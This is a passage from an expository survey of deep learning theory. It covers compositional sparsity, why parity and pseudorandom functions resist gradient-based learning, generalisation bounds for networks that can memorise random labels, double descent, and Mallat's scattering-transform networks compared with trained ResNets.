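As noted under test 1, Danhofer and colleagues' theorem is too broad, because it covers every function that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time. In the proof, a program that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of about T log T logic gates, and a gate with k inputs splits into k − 1 gates with two inputs each. Poggio's 2025 paper then replaces each gate with a small piece of network, so a deep network of reasonable size exists for every such function.

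A trained network that recognises dogs is itself a quick program made of small steps, so its success implies that the task is compositionally sparse, whatever the reason the network works. The definition also sets no limit on the number of constituents for a single collection of images, because it only stops that number from growing faster than a power of d. CIFAR-10 has only one value of d, 3,072, and any single number is below some power of 3,072.

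Still, the property does exclude most functions. Consider yes-or-no functions of 100 bits. A circuit with a million two-input gates can compute at most about 10^(13,000,000) of them, out of a total of roughly 10^(4 × 10²⁹). Since almost no function has a small circuit, it is a substantive fact that dog recognition seems to have one, but sorting a list and encrypting a message do too. Describing photographs in particular requires a narrower property, with few levels, constituents that combine neighbouring parts of the picture, and limited rates of change. Some data would lack this property, so researchers could test whether images have it, much as Alexander and colleagues measured entanglement.

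### Functions that no efficient method can learn

Encryption also shows that the existence of a good network implies little about whether it can be learned. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers, for example, is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering them from the product is hard. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983; journal version 1986) shows how to turn any one-way function, if such functions exist, into a family of functions that each have a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no efficient procedure can distinguish the function's values from those of a function chosen entirely at random, even after requesting values at as many inputs as time allows.

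No efficient learning method can study examples of such a function and predict its value at a new input better than chance. This is impossible for a truly random function, so a method that succeeded would distinguish the function from a random one, which the theorem rules out. Yet the function is quick to compute with the key, so it is compositionally sparse and a reasonably small deep network can represent it, although neither gradient descent nor any other efficient method can find the network's parameters from examples.

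Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that cryptographers only have problems they suspect are hard, and that some of those suspicions have recently weakened. Around the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson sees no immediate threat but thinks dismissing the result would be a mistake (*Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that they had "found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Tangermann, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, 2026).

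None of this undermines the theorem, because it assumes only that at least one one-way function exists. Breaking a particular scheme removes only that candidate. The assumption would fail if, for example, every puzzle with an easily checked solution turned out to be easy to solve, and neither company has announced anything like that. But the case for the assumption is a little weaker than it was, because much of it rests on people having searched for fast algorithms for decades without finding them, and AI systems are now finding some that people missed.

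### Gradient descent and parity

The labels people give to photographs are unlikely to behave like a cipher. Parity is a more worrying example of a function that is hard to learn, because it is so simple. The input is d bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in a secret subset of them is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10d units in one intermediate layer, more than enough to represent every parity of d bits. The networks did worse as d increased, and at about d = 30 they did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

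The reason is that the gradient contains almost no information about the secret subset. There are 2^d possible subsets, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at any setting of the parameters, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset has a mean square of at most

G² / 2^d

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For d = 30, that part typically has less than 1/32,000 of the size of G. Gradient descent takes practically the same step whichever subset is the right one. The bound has the same form for every architecture, so extra layers do not get around it, and *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the conclusion to any large family of functions that are almost independent of each other in pairs, unless someone chooses the inputs carefully.

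Each example gives a linear equation in d unknowns, and Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from little more than d examples. So parity is hard for gradient descent in particular. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 argument does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, must fail. A suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients at individual inputs.

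Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a version of the problem from pictures. Each picture was 28 by 28 pixels and showed one line, sloping up or down. A network received k pictures at once, and the label depended only on whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. Networks trained only on this label learned more slowly as k grew and eventually made no progress. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each line as a label, training was much faster. The networks could easily learn to recognize the lines, but they struggled to learn from the final label alone that the lines mattered.

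### Staircases and small weights

That result fits a corollary proved by Danhofer and colleagues, that any efficiently computable function can be learned given training examples for each of its constituent functions. ImageNet has no such examples, since its labels give a dog's breed but don't describe its ears or fur. If networks learn the intermediate steps anyway, they must somehow infer them from the final labels.

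Staircase functions show how this can happen. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity is a product, and consider

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The last term alone is a parity of four bits, which gradient descent would struggle to find among many more input bits. But x₁ by itself is correlated with the answer, so training finds it first. The network then needs only one more bit to get the second term, and it can learn the later terms in the same way. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that training one layer at a time learns such staircase functions in a reasonable time, on networks designed for the purpose.

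In a photograph, colour and texture may give some indication of whether there is a dog before a network has worked out any shapes. Testing this guess would require measuring which combinations of pixels carry information about the label. Danhofer and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can discover constituent functions on its own. They cite evidence that it can find which inputs matter to the first layer, which is a much weaker result.

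Older theorems showed that the number of examples a deep network needs depends on the few variables in each constituent function instead of on the total number of variables, d, but only for networks with fewer parameters than examples, which excludes most networks in use. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by allowing any number of units and limiting the product of the layers' weight sizes instead. For a tree of two-variable constituents, its bound on the error depends on d only through log d and a factor that grows as a power of d. Without the tree, the exponent itself worsens slightly faster than in proportion to d.

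The bound is an enormous improvement but still far from useful. For eight inputs and constituents that change at a limited rate, the formula gives an error that falls as n^(−1/20), where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many examples. With 4,096 inputs, the factor is about 10²². Under the older theorems, it was only about four. Huang and colleagues say that nobody knows whether their bounds are the best possible. The bounds apply to the network that best fits the examples within the limit on weights, which gradient descent may not find.

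### Why theorists must assume something about the data

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning arbitrary labellings. If one-way functions exist, the result of Goldreich and colleagues rules out a guarantee even for labellings that a small network represents perfectly. A proof that networks learn to recognise photographs must therefore use some fact about photographs and their labels besides recognition being quick to compute, and someone must check that fact on real images.

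*Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (Hoang and Guerraoui, 2018) defines the logical depth of a picture or other data as the running time of the shortest program that produces it. The paper conjectures that most everyday data have a large logical depth that running many computers in parallel cannot reduce, and that deep networks do better than shallow ones for this reason. The definition does not mention networks, but logical depth cannot be measured in general, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given photograph.

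Compositional sparsity in its general form fails test 1 for a different reason, because every task that a computer can do quickly has it. The narrower form, with small local constituents in a few levels, could pass, but the CIFAR-10 experiment compares networks and does not measure the property in the images. On test 2, the representation theorems show that the property is enough for a good network to exist, but not that ordinary training finds the network or that learning fails without the property. Abbe and colleagues proved results about training, but for special networks and functions of bits. Nobody has yet shown that photographs meet any condition strong enough to guarantee learning.

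## Why do networks that could memorise their training images still recognise new ones?

Guarantees that depend on facts about photographs are hard to prove because someone must first find those facts. For decades, theorists worked with guarantees that need almost no such facts. They assumed only that new images come from the same source as the training images and that the learning method chooses from a limited class of functions. Deep networks strain the second assumption because they can memorise every training image, yet they still recognise new ones.

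### How a classical bound works

Suppose we choose a function before seeing any labels, then measure its error rate on 50,000 random examples. Like an opinion poll, this sample gives an estimate of the function's true error, which is its error rate on all images from the same source. The chance that the true error exceeds the measured one by more than 0.55 percentage points is less than one in twenty.

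Training breaks this reasoning, because the computer picks a function for doing well on those very examples. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right, but that person's next ten guesses will be no better than anyone else's. The classical solution is to require that measured and true error lie close together for every function in the class at once, so that it no longer matters which one training picks. Theorists call this uniform convergence. If the class H contains |H| functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

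true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A richer class has a larger |H| and so a weaker guarantee. When the class is infinite, a measure of its capacity replaces ln |H|. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Uniform convergence holds for every possible source of data exactly when the capacity is finite (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Capacity need not follow the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

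The formula gives absurd results for real networks. A small network for CIFAR-10 might have 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits. The class then has 2^52,780,864 members, and the formula limits the gap between training and true error to about 1,900 percentage points. Any bound of 100 per cent or more is vacuous, since no error rate can be higher. It remained possible that gradient descent only ever reached a small part of the class, and that a bound for this part alone would be useful.

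### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using the shuffled-label experiment that Hasson and colleagues describe. They replaced every training label with a random one and kept the images, network and training settings the same. They used Inception, a convolutional network design from Google, in a small version for CIFAR-10 and a full-sized one for ImageNet.

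| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100 | 9.78 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on the test set, because the labels had no relation to the images. But they still fitted the training set, in only a few times as many steps as they needed for the true labels. They also fitted images made of noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks memorised the bad labels and still learned from the good ones, though the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of bad labels grew.

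Even a small network can memorise its training images. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one intermediate layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each, which for CIFAR-10 means 103,072 weights. In the proof, a weighted sum sends each image to its own point on a line, and each unit switches on just before one of the points. The first image activates only the first unit, so we can set that unit's output weight to give the first label. The second image activates the first two units, so we can set the second unit's weight to make up the difference between the first unit's output and the second label. We can set the remaining weights in the same way, one image at a time.

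Engineers use several techniques, known as regularisation, to discourage memorising. Data augmentation adds cropped and recoloured copies of the training images, weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout switches off random units during training. On ImageNet with true labels, Inception V3 reached 77.84 per cent test accuracy with all three, 72.95 per cent with augmentation alone and 59.80 per cent with none. Regularisation helps, but even without it the network was about 600 times as accurate as guessing. It also doesn't prevent memorising, since the same network reached 91.18 per cent training accuracy on random ImageNet labels with weight decay and dropout on. A small AlexNet with weight decay was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Augmentation helped most, and it is the only one of the three that uses a fact about photographs, that a cropped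 picture of a dog still shows a dog.

With random labels on CIFAR-10, training and test error differ by 90 percentage points, so any valid bound on the gap must be at least that large. A bound that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the number of images is equally large for the true labels, where the gap is about 14 points, so it cannot explain the smaller gap. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and on uniform stability, which measures how much the trained function could change if one example were different, whatever the labels.

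The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or the trained network. The classical theorems also remain true. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these theorems guarantee success for simple classes but do not imply failure for rich ones.

### Functions that are simple only on a large scale

After 2016, many theorists derived bounds on test error from properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether two such bounds improve with more data. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using one image per step. With 16 times as many training images, the test error fell by more than two-thirds, while the bounds grew more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better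 with more images per step, but a useful explanation should not depend on that choice.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem, and they constructed an example in which it must fail. Each input has a short part that indicates the label y, which is +1 or −1, and a long part that is random noise, with far more coordinates than there are training examples. The classifier is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Its weights start at zero and are updated by one step of gradient descent on each example.

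On a new input, the short part contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about 1 if there are 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, so the sign of the output is almost always right. A training input adds about 32y more, because the weights include a copy of that input's own noise. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the same weights give an output of about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong every time. The reversed examples are as likely to be drawn as the originals, because the noise is symmetric.

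Uniform convergence requires a set of typical samples, leaving out only a small share δ, on which every function that training can produce has nearly its true error. But each function has its own reversed sample, and leaving out a small share of samples cannot remove them all. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that if every function errs on less than a share ε of new inputs, the best possible uniform convergence bound on the gap between training error and true error is still at least 1 − ε. This holds even after we discard every function that training would never return, so studying which functions gradient descent tends to find cannot make the method work here.

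Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on fresh random points was small and fell with more training data. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training examples.

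This remains a conjecture for photographs, since both examples use artificial data. Uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. The proof concerns bounds that limit the gap in both directions, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual one-directional bounds also fail in their examples.

### Harmless overfitting and double descent

Linear models, like deep networks, can fit noise in their training data exactly and still perform well on new examples. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST labels exactly by solving a system of linear equations, with no regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. When there are at least as many adjustable weights as examples, such a system usually has infinitely many exact solutions. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

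Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when this solution is harmless. The answer depends on the spectrum of the data, which lists how much the inputs vary along each of their principal directions. Suppose that k directions vary a lot and contain the pattern to be learned, and that N others vary a little, all by about the same amount. The solution then uses the strong directions to fit the pattern, and spreads the errors in the labels thinly over the weak ones. A new example has its own random values in the weak directions, so the memorised errors nearly cancel. If σ² is the variance of the label noise, fitting it adds a squared error of roughly

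σ² (k/n + n/N)

With 50,000 examples, 500 strong directions and 5 million weak ones, the extra error from fitting noise is 2 per cent of the noise variance σ². To keep this error small, there must be far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak ones. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small enough not to drown out the pattern. If the weak directions have unequal variances λᵢ, then (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² replaces N, the number of weak directions. If these variances drop too quickly, there are too few effective weak directions to spread the noise across.

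The same calculation explains double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. With 100 examples and d independent features of equal variance, fitting noise of variance σ² adds σ²·d/(99 − d) to the expected test error when d is below 99, and σ²·100/(d − 101) when d is above 101.

| Number of features | Added squared error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
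| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When there are about as many features as examples, the model needs very large weights to fit the labels exactly. With many more features, many exact fits exist, and the smallest of them has modest weights. The table covers only the error caused by noise. If all features are equally strong, a larger model also recovers less of the true pattern, which is why the spectrum needs a few directions that are stronger than the rest.

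Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent in 2019 and found it in decision trees as well as neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the first reports to 1989 and reproduces double descent with both a linear model and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network.

However, a small sum of squared weights does not always explain good performance on new images. When Zhang and colleagues first passed the MNIST images through a filter that picks out edges and textures, the choice of features mattered more than the size of the weights. The test error halved to 0.6 per cent, even though the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

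### A soft preference for short descriptions

Wilson recommends choosing a very large class of functions with a soft preference for the simpler members, rather than the small class recommended in classical theory. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a line if the data lie on one, uses higher powers if they follow a complicated curve, and fits the noise exactly if they are pure noise. This polynomial behaves much as deep networks do, and its behaviour is not considered mysterious.

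A bound that is decades old covers such models. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. We can choose P so that a function h that takes b bits to describe in some fixed code has weight 2^(−b), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69b. On CIFAR-10, a description of 4.5 kilobytes limits the gap between training and test accuracy to about 50 percentage points, and one of 180 bytes limits it to about 10.

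This bound can distinguish learning from memorising. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, and almost no random labelling has a much shorter description. A function that reproduces such labels must be about that long, so the formula allows a gap of 107 points, which guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that nobody yet had a formal measure by which these enormous models were simple, but Wilson replies that description length is such a measure.

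Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree. They argue that theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of functions but not to the simplicity of an individual function, which has no fixed meaning because a different code can make any function short. Both sides are partly right, because the bound above does apply to individual functions but holds for any weights, including weights that favour very complicated functions. The guarantee holds because only a few functions can have a large weight. The bound therefore guarantees a small gap when training ends at a function that had a large weight before anyone saw the labels, whether or not that function is simple. Whether training on photographs leads to such functions depends on the photographs.

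### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Roberts illustrates with nine-pixel images, seems to imply that no preference for one kind of function can help in general. Averaged over all possible labellings, a preference for short functions must hurt as much as it helps.

Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, reply that this average has little to do with the problems people care about. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Nearly all labellings have close to the maximum complexity. Fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of the possible labellings of the CIFAR-10 training set has a description even 10,000 bits shorter than the full 166,000. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely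 over noise. Real problems share a great deal of structure, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a preference for low complexity that suits this structure. One method can then succeed on many real problems without contradicting the theorem.

That is a much weaker assumption than compositional sparsity with small local parts, and it may be enough to explain why a short function with few training errors also works on new images. It does not explain why training finds such a function. A parity of 30 bits can be described in about 30 bits, yet gradient descent fails to learn it. If one-way functions exist, gradient descent also fails to learn functions with a short secret key. Recognising photographs must therefore have some property besides a short description that makes it learnable.

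### Bounds for real networks

Calculating a number from the formula for an actual network requires a short description of that network. Most attempts use PAC-Bayes bounds, which replace the single function with a distribution over similar ones. If slightly different weights do equally well, the description can specify the weights less precisely and so use fewer bits.

In 2018, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* reported the first bound below 100 per cent on error for new ImageNet images, at 96.5 per cent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved on it by training networks to be compressible. They let the weights change only along a limited number of random directions, rounded the coordinates to a few values, and stored them in an efficient code. Their bounds were 58.2 per cent for CIFAR-10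 and 93.5 per cent for ImageNet, where random guessing has error rates of 90 and 99.9 per cent. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound rose to 100 per cent. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks became harder to compress and did worse on new images.

Those figures are informative but far from the real error rates. The ImageNet network that gave the best guarantee took up 46.3 kilobytes. By the formula, that allows a gap of roughly 32 points, so most of the 93.5 must be errors that the compressed network already makes on its training images. The 2018 work had estimated that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy would yield a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kilobytes. Compression has come close to that size, but only by giving up most of the accuracy. This modestly supports test 5 of the empirical view, since the descriptions short enough to give a strong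 guarantee are much less accurate than the full network.

Researchers get much tighter bounds by holding back some of the labelled images. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the training set, used that network as the starting point of the description, and computed the bound on the rest. This lowered the bounds to 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 40.9 per cent for ImageNet. The tightest bounds of 2026 also use held-back images. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports them beside the test errors, along with an earlier result from the same year by Bazinet and colleagues.

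| Images | Classifier | Test error (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 trained from scratch (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 trained from scratch (Göring and colleagues) | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features (Göring and colleagues) | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features (Göring and colleagues) | 20.9 | 23.1 |

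DINOv2 is a large network trained on unlabelled images. For the last two rows, Göring and colleagues kept it fixed and gave each new image the most common label among the labelled images with the closest internal representations. Those bounds cover only this simple classifier, not the training of DINOv2, so the 23.1 per cent is not comparable with the 93.5 per cent for a network trained on ImageNet from scratch.

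For the ResNets, the researchers divided the training images into five parts and trained another network on four of them. They then measured how often the nearest-neighbour rule misclassified images in the fifth part, how often that rule disagreed with the new network, and how often the new network disagreed with the one trained on all the images. For ResNet-50, these rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, and allowances for sampling error raised the total to 12.4 per cent.

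*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports an error bound of 30 per cent for an unmodified ImageNet network with an error of 20 per cent. But apart from the training error, the computable bound depends only on how the images are spread over regions of the input space. A network that had memorised random labels would get nearly the same bound, although its true error would be 99.9 per cent. The theorem covers networks that depend on the training data in any way, including this one, so it can't be right as stated, and the 30 per cent figure is not evidence of progress.

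### Certificate or explanation?

If we only want a guarantee, we can test the network on images it did not train on. ResNet-50 misclassifies 4.3 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so by the opinion-poll argument its true error is below about 5.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is tighter than the 12.4 per cent one and needs no theory of networks.

A bound is therefore interesting only if it also explains something. Lotfi and colleagues criticise their own tightest bounds for this reason. When a network has already learned the task from part of the images, the rest of the training adds almost nothing, and the bound amounts to a count of errors on the held-back images. Lotfi and colleagues consider their looser bounds of 58.2 and 93.5 per cent more informative because these cover all of the learning.

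Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, doubt that even the looser ones explain much. They found that the complexity term in Lotfi and colleagues' bound hardly changes with the number of training images on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The bound follows the test error mainly because the compressed network's training error does. Other measures are worse. For example, on a collection of clothing pictures, one popular measure of weight size changed about a millionfold when they switched to another common variant of gradient descent, while the test error barely changed.

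Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that their bounds favour smaller networks although larger ones usually do better on new images. Wilson, a co-author, argues that larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple functions, because good, simple solutions take up a larger share of their possible parameter settings. He cites an experiment in which researchers sampled random parameters until some fitted the data, and the results were competitive with ordinary training. If this result held for large networks on photographs, the explanation would lie in the functions a network tends to represent, not in the details of gradient descent.

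Zhang and Louis have some evidence for this. They computed a bound on the error for new images from the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. The bound ranked three image collections correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in error with more data. Computing it doesn't require a trained network, so it comes closer to a prediction than the compression bounds do. But they calculated the probability with an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks and leaves out feature learning, and they tested the bound on two-class versions of small, simple image collections.

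To look for a cause, Göring and colleagues trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers with an added penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of images of the same digit. Training accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, while test accuracy fell towards the 10 per cent that guessing would give. They also varied the width of a ResNet-18 to produce double descent, and found that the nearest-neighbour rule improved steadily with width. The bump in test error came from the network's last layer, which made poor use of good representations when the network was only just large enough to fit the labels.

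In both experiments, generalisation comes from the representation, but this explanation comes close to restating what it is meant to explain. If a representation puts new pictures of a digit near old pictures of the same digit, most of the recognition is already done. Göring and colleagues say it is still an open question how gradient descent builds such a representation.

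## Can a network designed from mathematics match a trained one?

If a good internal representation lets a network recognise new photographs, mathematicians could try to design one themselves instead of finding it by gradient descent. Test 3 requires a design of this kind. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat and his co-workers have pursued one for over a decade. They start from the fact that, in nearly any photograph, an object's label stays the same when the object moves slightly or its outline bends slightly.

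### The scattering transform

*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) describes the scattering transform, a layered network that repeats three operations. Its filters come from a formula, and training does not change them.

1. **Wavelet filtering.** A wavelet is a short ripple that fades out at its edges and whose positive and negative parts add up to zero. The computer lays the ripple over every position in the image, multiplies it by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The result is large where the picture has detail of the same width and direction as the ripple. Stretched and rotated copies of the ripple each produce their own map of responses, called a channel.
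2. **Modulus.** Each wavelet is really a pair of ripples, one a quarter of a wavelength ahead of the other. If their responses are a and b, the network keeps only √(a² + b²). Suppose that stripes in the picture match the ripple, with responses 1 and 0. If the picture moves by a quarter of a wavelength, the responses become 0 and 1, but the modulus is still 1.
3. **Averaging.** The network averages the moduli over a window 2^J pixels wide, so movements much smaller than the window hardly matter. The modulus has to come first, because the raw responses of a wavelet average to zero over any picture.

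Some versions replace the modulus with a rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero. They apply it to ripples at four offsets and average the results to approximate the modulus.

Averaging discards the arrangement of the details inside each window. To recover some of it, the network treats each map of moduli as a new picture and applies coarser wavelets to it. If ⋆ stands for laying a filter over every position, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets and φ is the averaging window, the two layers of output are

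|x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ and ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

With eight directions and three scales, the first layer has 24 channels. The second has 192, because there are three pairs of scales and each allows 8 × 8 pairs of directions. Adding the plain average of the picture gives 217 numbers per colour at each position. Bruna and Mallat found that a third layer hardly improved classification.

### What the theorems guarantee

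Mallat proved a limit on how much the representation can change when a picture moves or bends. For a smooth deformation, it has roughly this form:

change in representation ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (shift / 2^J + stretch)

Here C is a constant, m is the number of layers and ‖x‖ measures the overall strength of the image. The shift is the farthest any point moves, and the stretch is the highest rate at which the movement varies from place to place. If the whole image moves by one pixel, the stretch is zero, and with a window of 16 pixels the bracket equals 1/16.

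The Fourier transform of a picture shows why this is worth proving. The strengths of its waves stay the same when the picture moves, but a tiny deformation can change the list of strengths completely. If someone enlarges the picture by 1 per cent, a wave that repeated 100 times across it now repeats 99 times, so its strength shows up under a different wave. Wavelets avoid this problem because each responds to a range of widths. Bruna and Mallat did not want complete invariance to bending, since the digit 1 can be bent into a 7.

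Similar theorems hold for networks that do not use wavelets. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, proved such guarantees for many other filters, including random and learned ones, and for most common non-linearities. They conclude that the guarantees come from the network's structure, in which each layer applies filters, a non-linearity and pooling. If so, the guarantees cannot explain why a trained network recognises more than a network with random filters does. They explain how both networks can ignore some irrelevant changes, which is only part of telling a dog from a cat.

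### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat gave the scattering representation to standard classifiers. With all 60,000 training digits of MNIST, the error was 0.43 per cent, against 0.53 per cent for a convolutional network that had learned its filters. With only 300 digits, the errors were 4.7 and 7.2 per cent respectively. They also used CUReT, a collection of photographs of 61 materials under varying light and from varying angles. With 46 training pictures of each material, the error was 0.2 per cent, against about 1.5 per cent for the best earlier method.

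Handwritten digits and textures both suit the theory. Digits differ mainly through small movements and bends, and textures repeat, so averages describe them well. Bruna and Mallat already expected trouble with photographs of objects, which vary in ways that no short list of transformations covers. They suggested using scattering for the first two layers and learning the rest.

Later experiments found that networks with fixed early layers were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) reports a top-5 error on ImageNet of 11.4 per cent for a fixed scattering transform followed by ten trained layers, compared with 11.1 per cent for ResNet-18, which has about as many parameters. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) reports that the mixed design does substantially better than a fully trained network when there are few labelled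 images.

Scattering on its own does much worse on ImageNet. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) put the kind of classifier used in AlexNet on top of a fixed scattering transform and got a top-5 accuracy of 65.3 per cent, against 79.1 per cent for AlexNet. They attribute the gap to clutter and the varied structure of objects, which invariance to small movements does not remove.

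They then added one learned table of patterns, called a dictionary, and described each list of scattering values as a sum of a few of those patterns. This was enough to beat AlexNet. They also proved that their procedure for choosing the patterns converges exponentially fast if the patterns overlap very little. The dictionary learned from ImageNet did not meet that condition, but the procedure still converged exponentially fast.

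### From 73 per cent error to 30

In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) added learned parts to the scattering transform one kind at a time. The errors in this table are for one guess per image.

| Network | What training sets | ImageNet error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | the classifier and one mixing of channels just before it | 73.0 | 27.7 |
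| Scattering with projections | also a mixing of channels after every wavelet layer | 42.3 | 12.8 |
| Scattering with projections and soft-thresholding | also a thresholding step in every layer | 31.4 | 8.0 |
| The same with a thresholded rectifier | the same parts | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary ResNet | all filters | 30.2 (ResNet-18) | 8.8 (ResNet-20) |

A projection works on one position of the image at a time. It replaces the list of channel values at that position, which might record strong vertical stripes at a small scale and weak diagonal ones at a larger scale, with a shorter list. Each new entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. Training sets the weights, which are the same at every position. Since a projection never combines neighbouring positions, only the fixed wavelets combine information across space.

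In the thresholding step, the network expands the shorter list again, for instance from 512 values to 2,048, by taking more weighted sums. It then moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount, called the threshold, so that small values become zero. Finally, it converts the result back into 512 values. Training sets the weights, but a formula sets the threshold at 1.5 times the typical size of a value. The rectifier version uses a lower threshold and also discards negative values.

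These steps have to happen at every scale. Earlier networks that put several learned layers on top of a finished scattering transform had nearly twice the error.

A supporter of the structural view can point out that the final 12-layer network matches ResNet-18 without learned spatial filters or thresholds. Much of training normally goes into learning filters that combine neighbouring pixels, and here a formula from the 1980s and 1990s replaces those learned filters.

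The rest of the table gives some support to the empirical view. Without learned mixing at every layer, the network classifies 27 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, and learning across channels raises this to 70.3 per cent. The final network has 31.2 million parameters, nearly three times as many as ResNet-18.

No theory specifies what the learned weights should be. Zarka, Guth and Mallat suggest that the projections remove variation that does not help distinguish the classes. When that variation comes from rotation, for example, fixed wavelets across the directions can replace the learned weights, but they perform worse. Zarka, Guth and Mallat call the mathematical properties of the learned parts "a major mathematical issue". Without understanding those properties, nobody can predict which tasks such a network will do well on.

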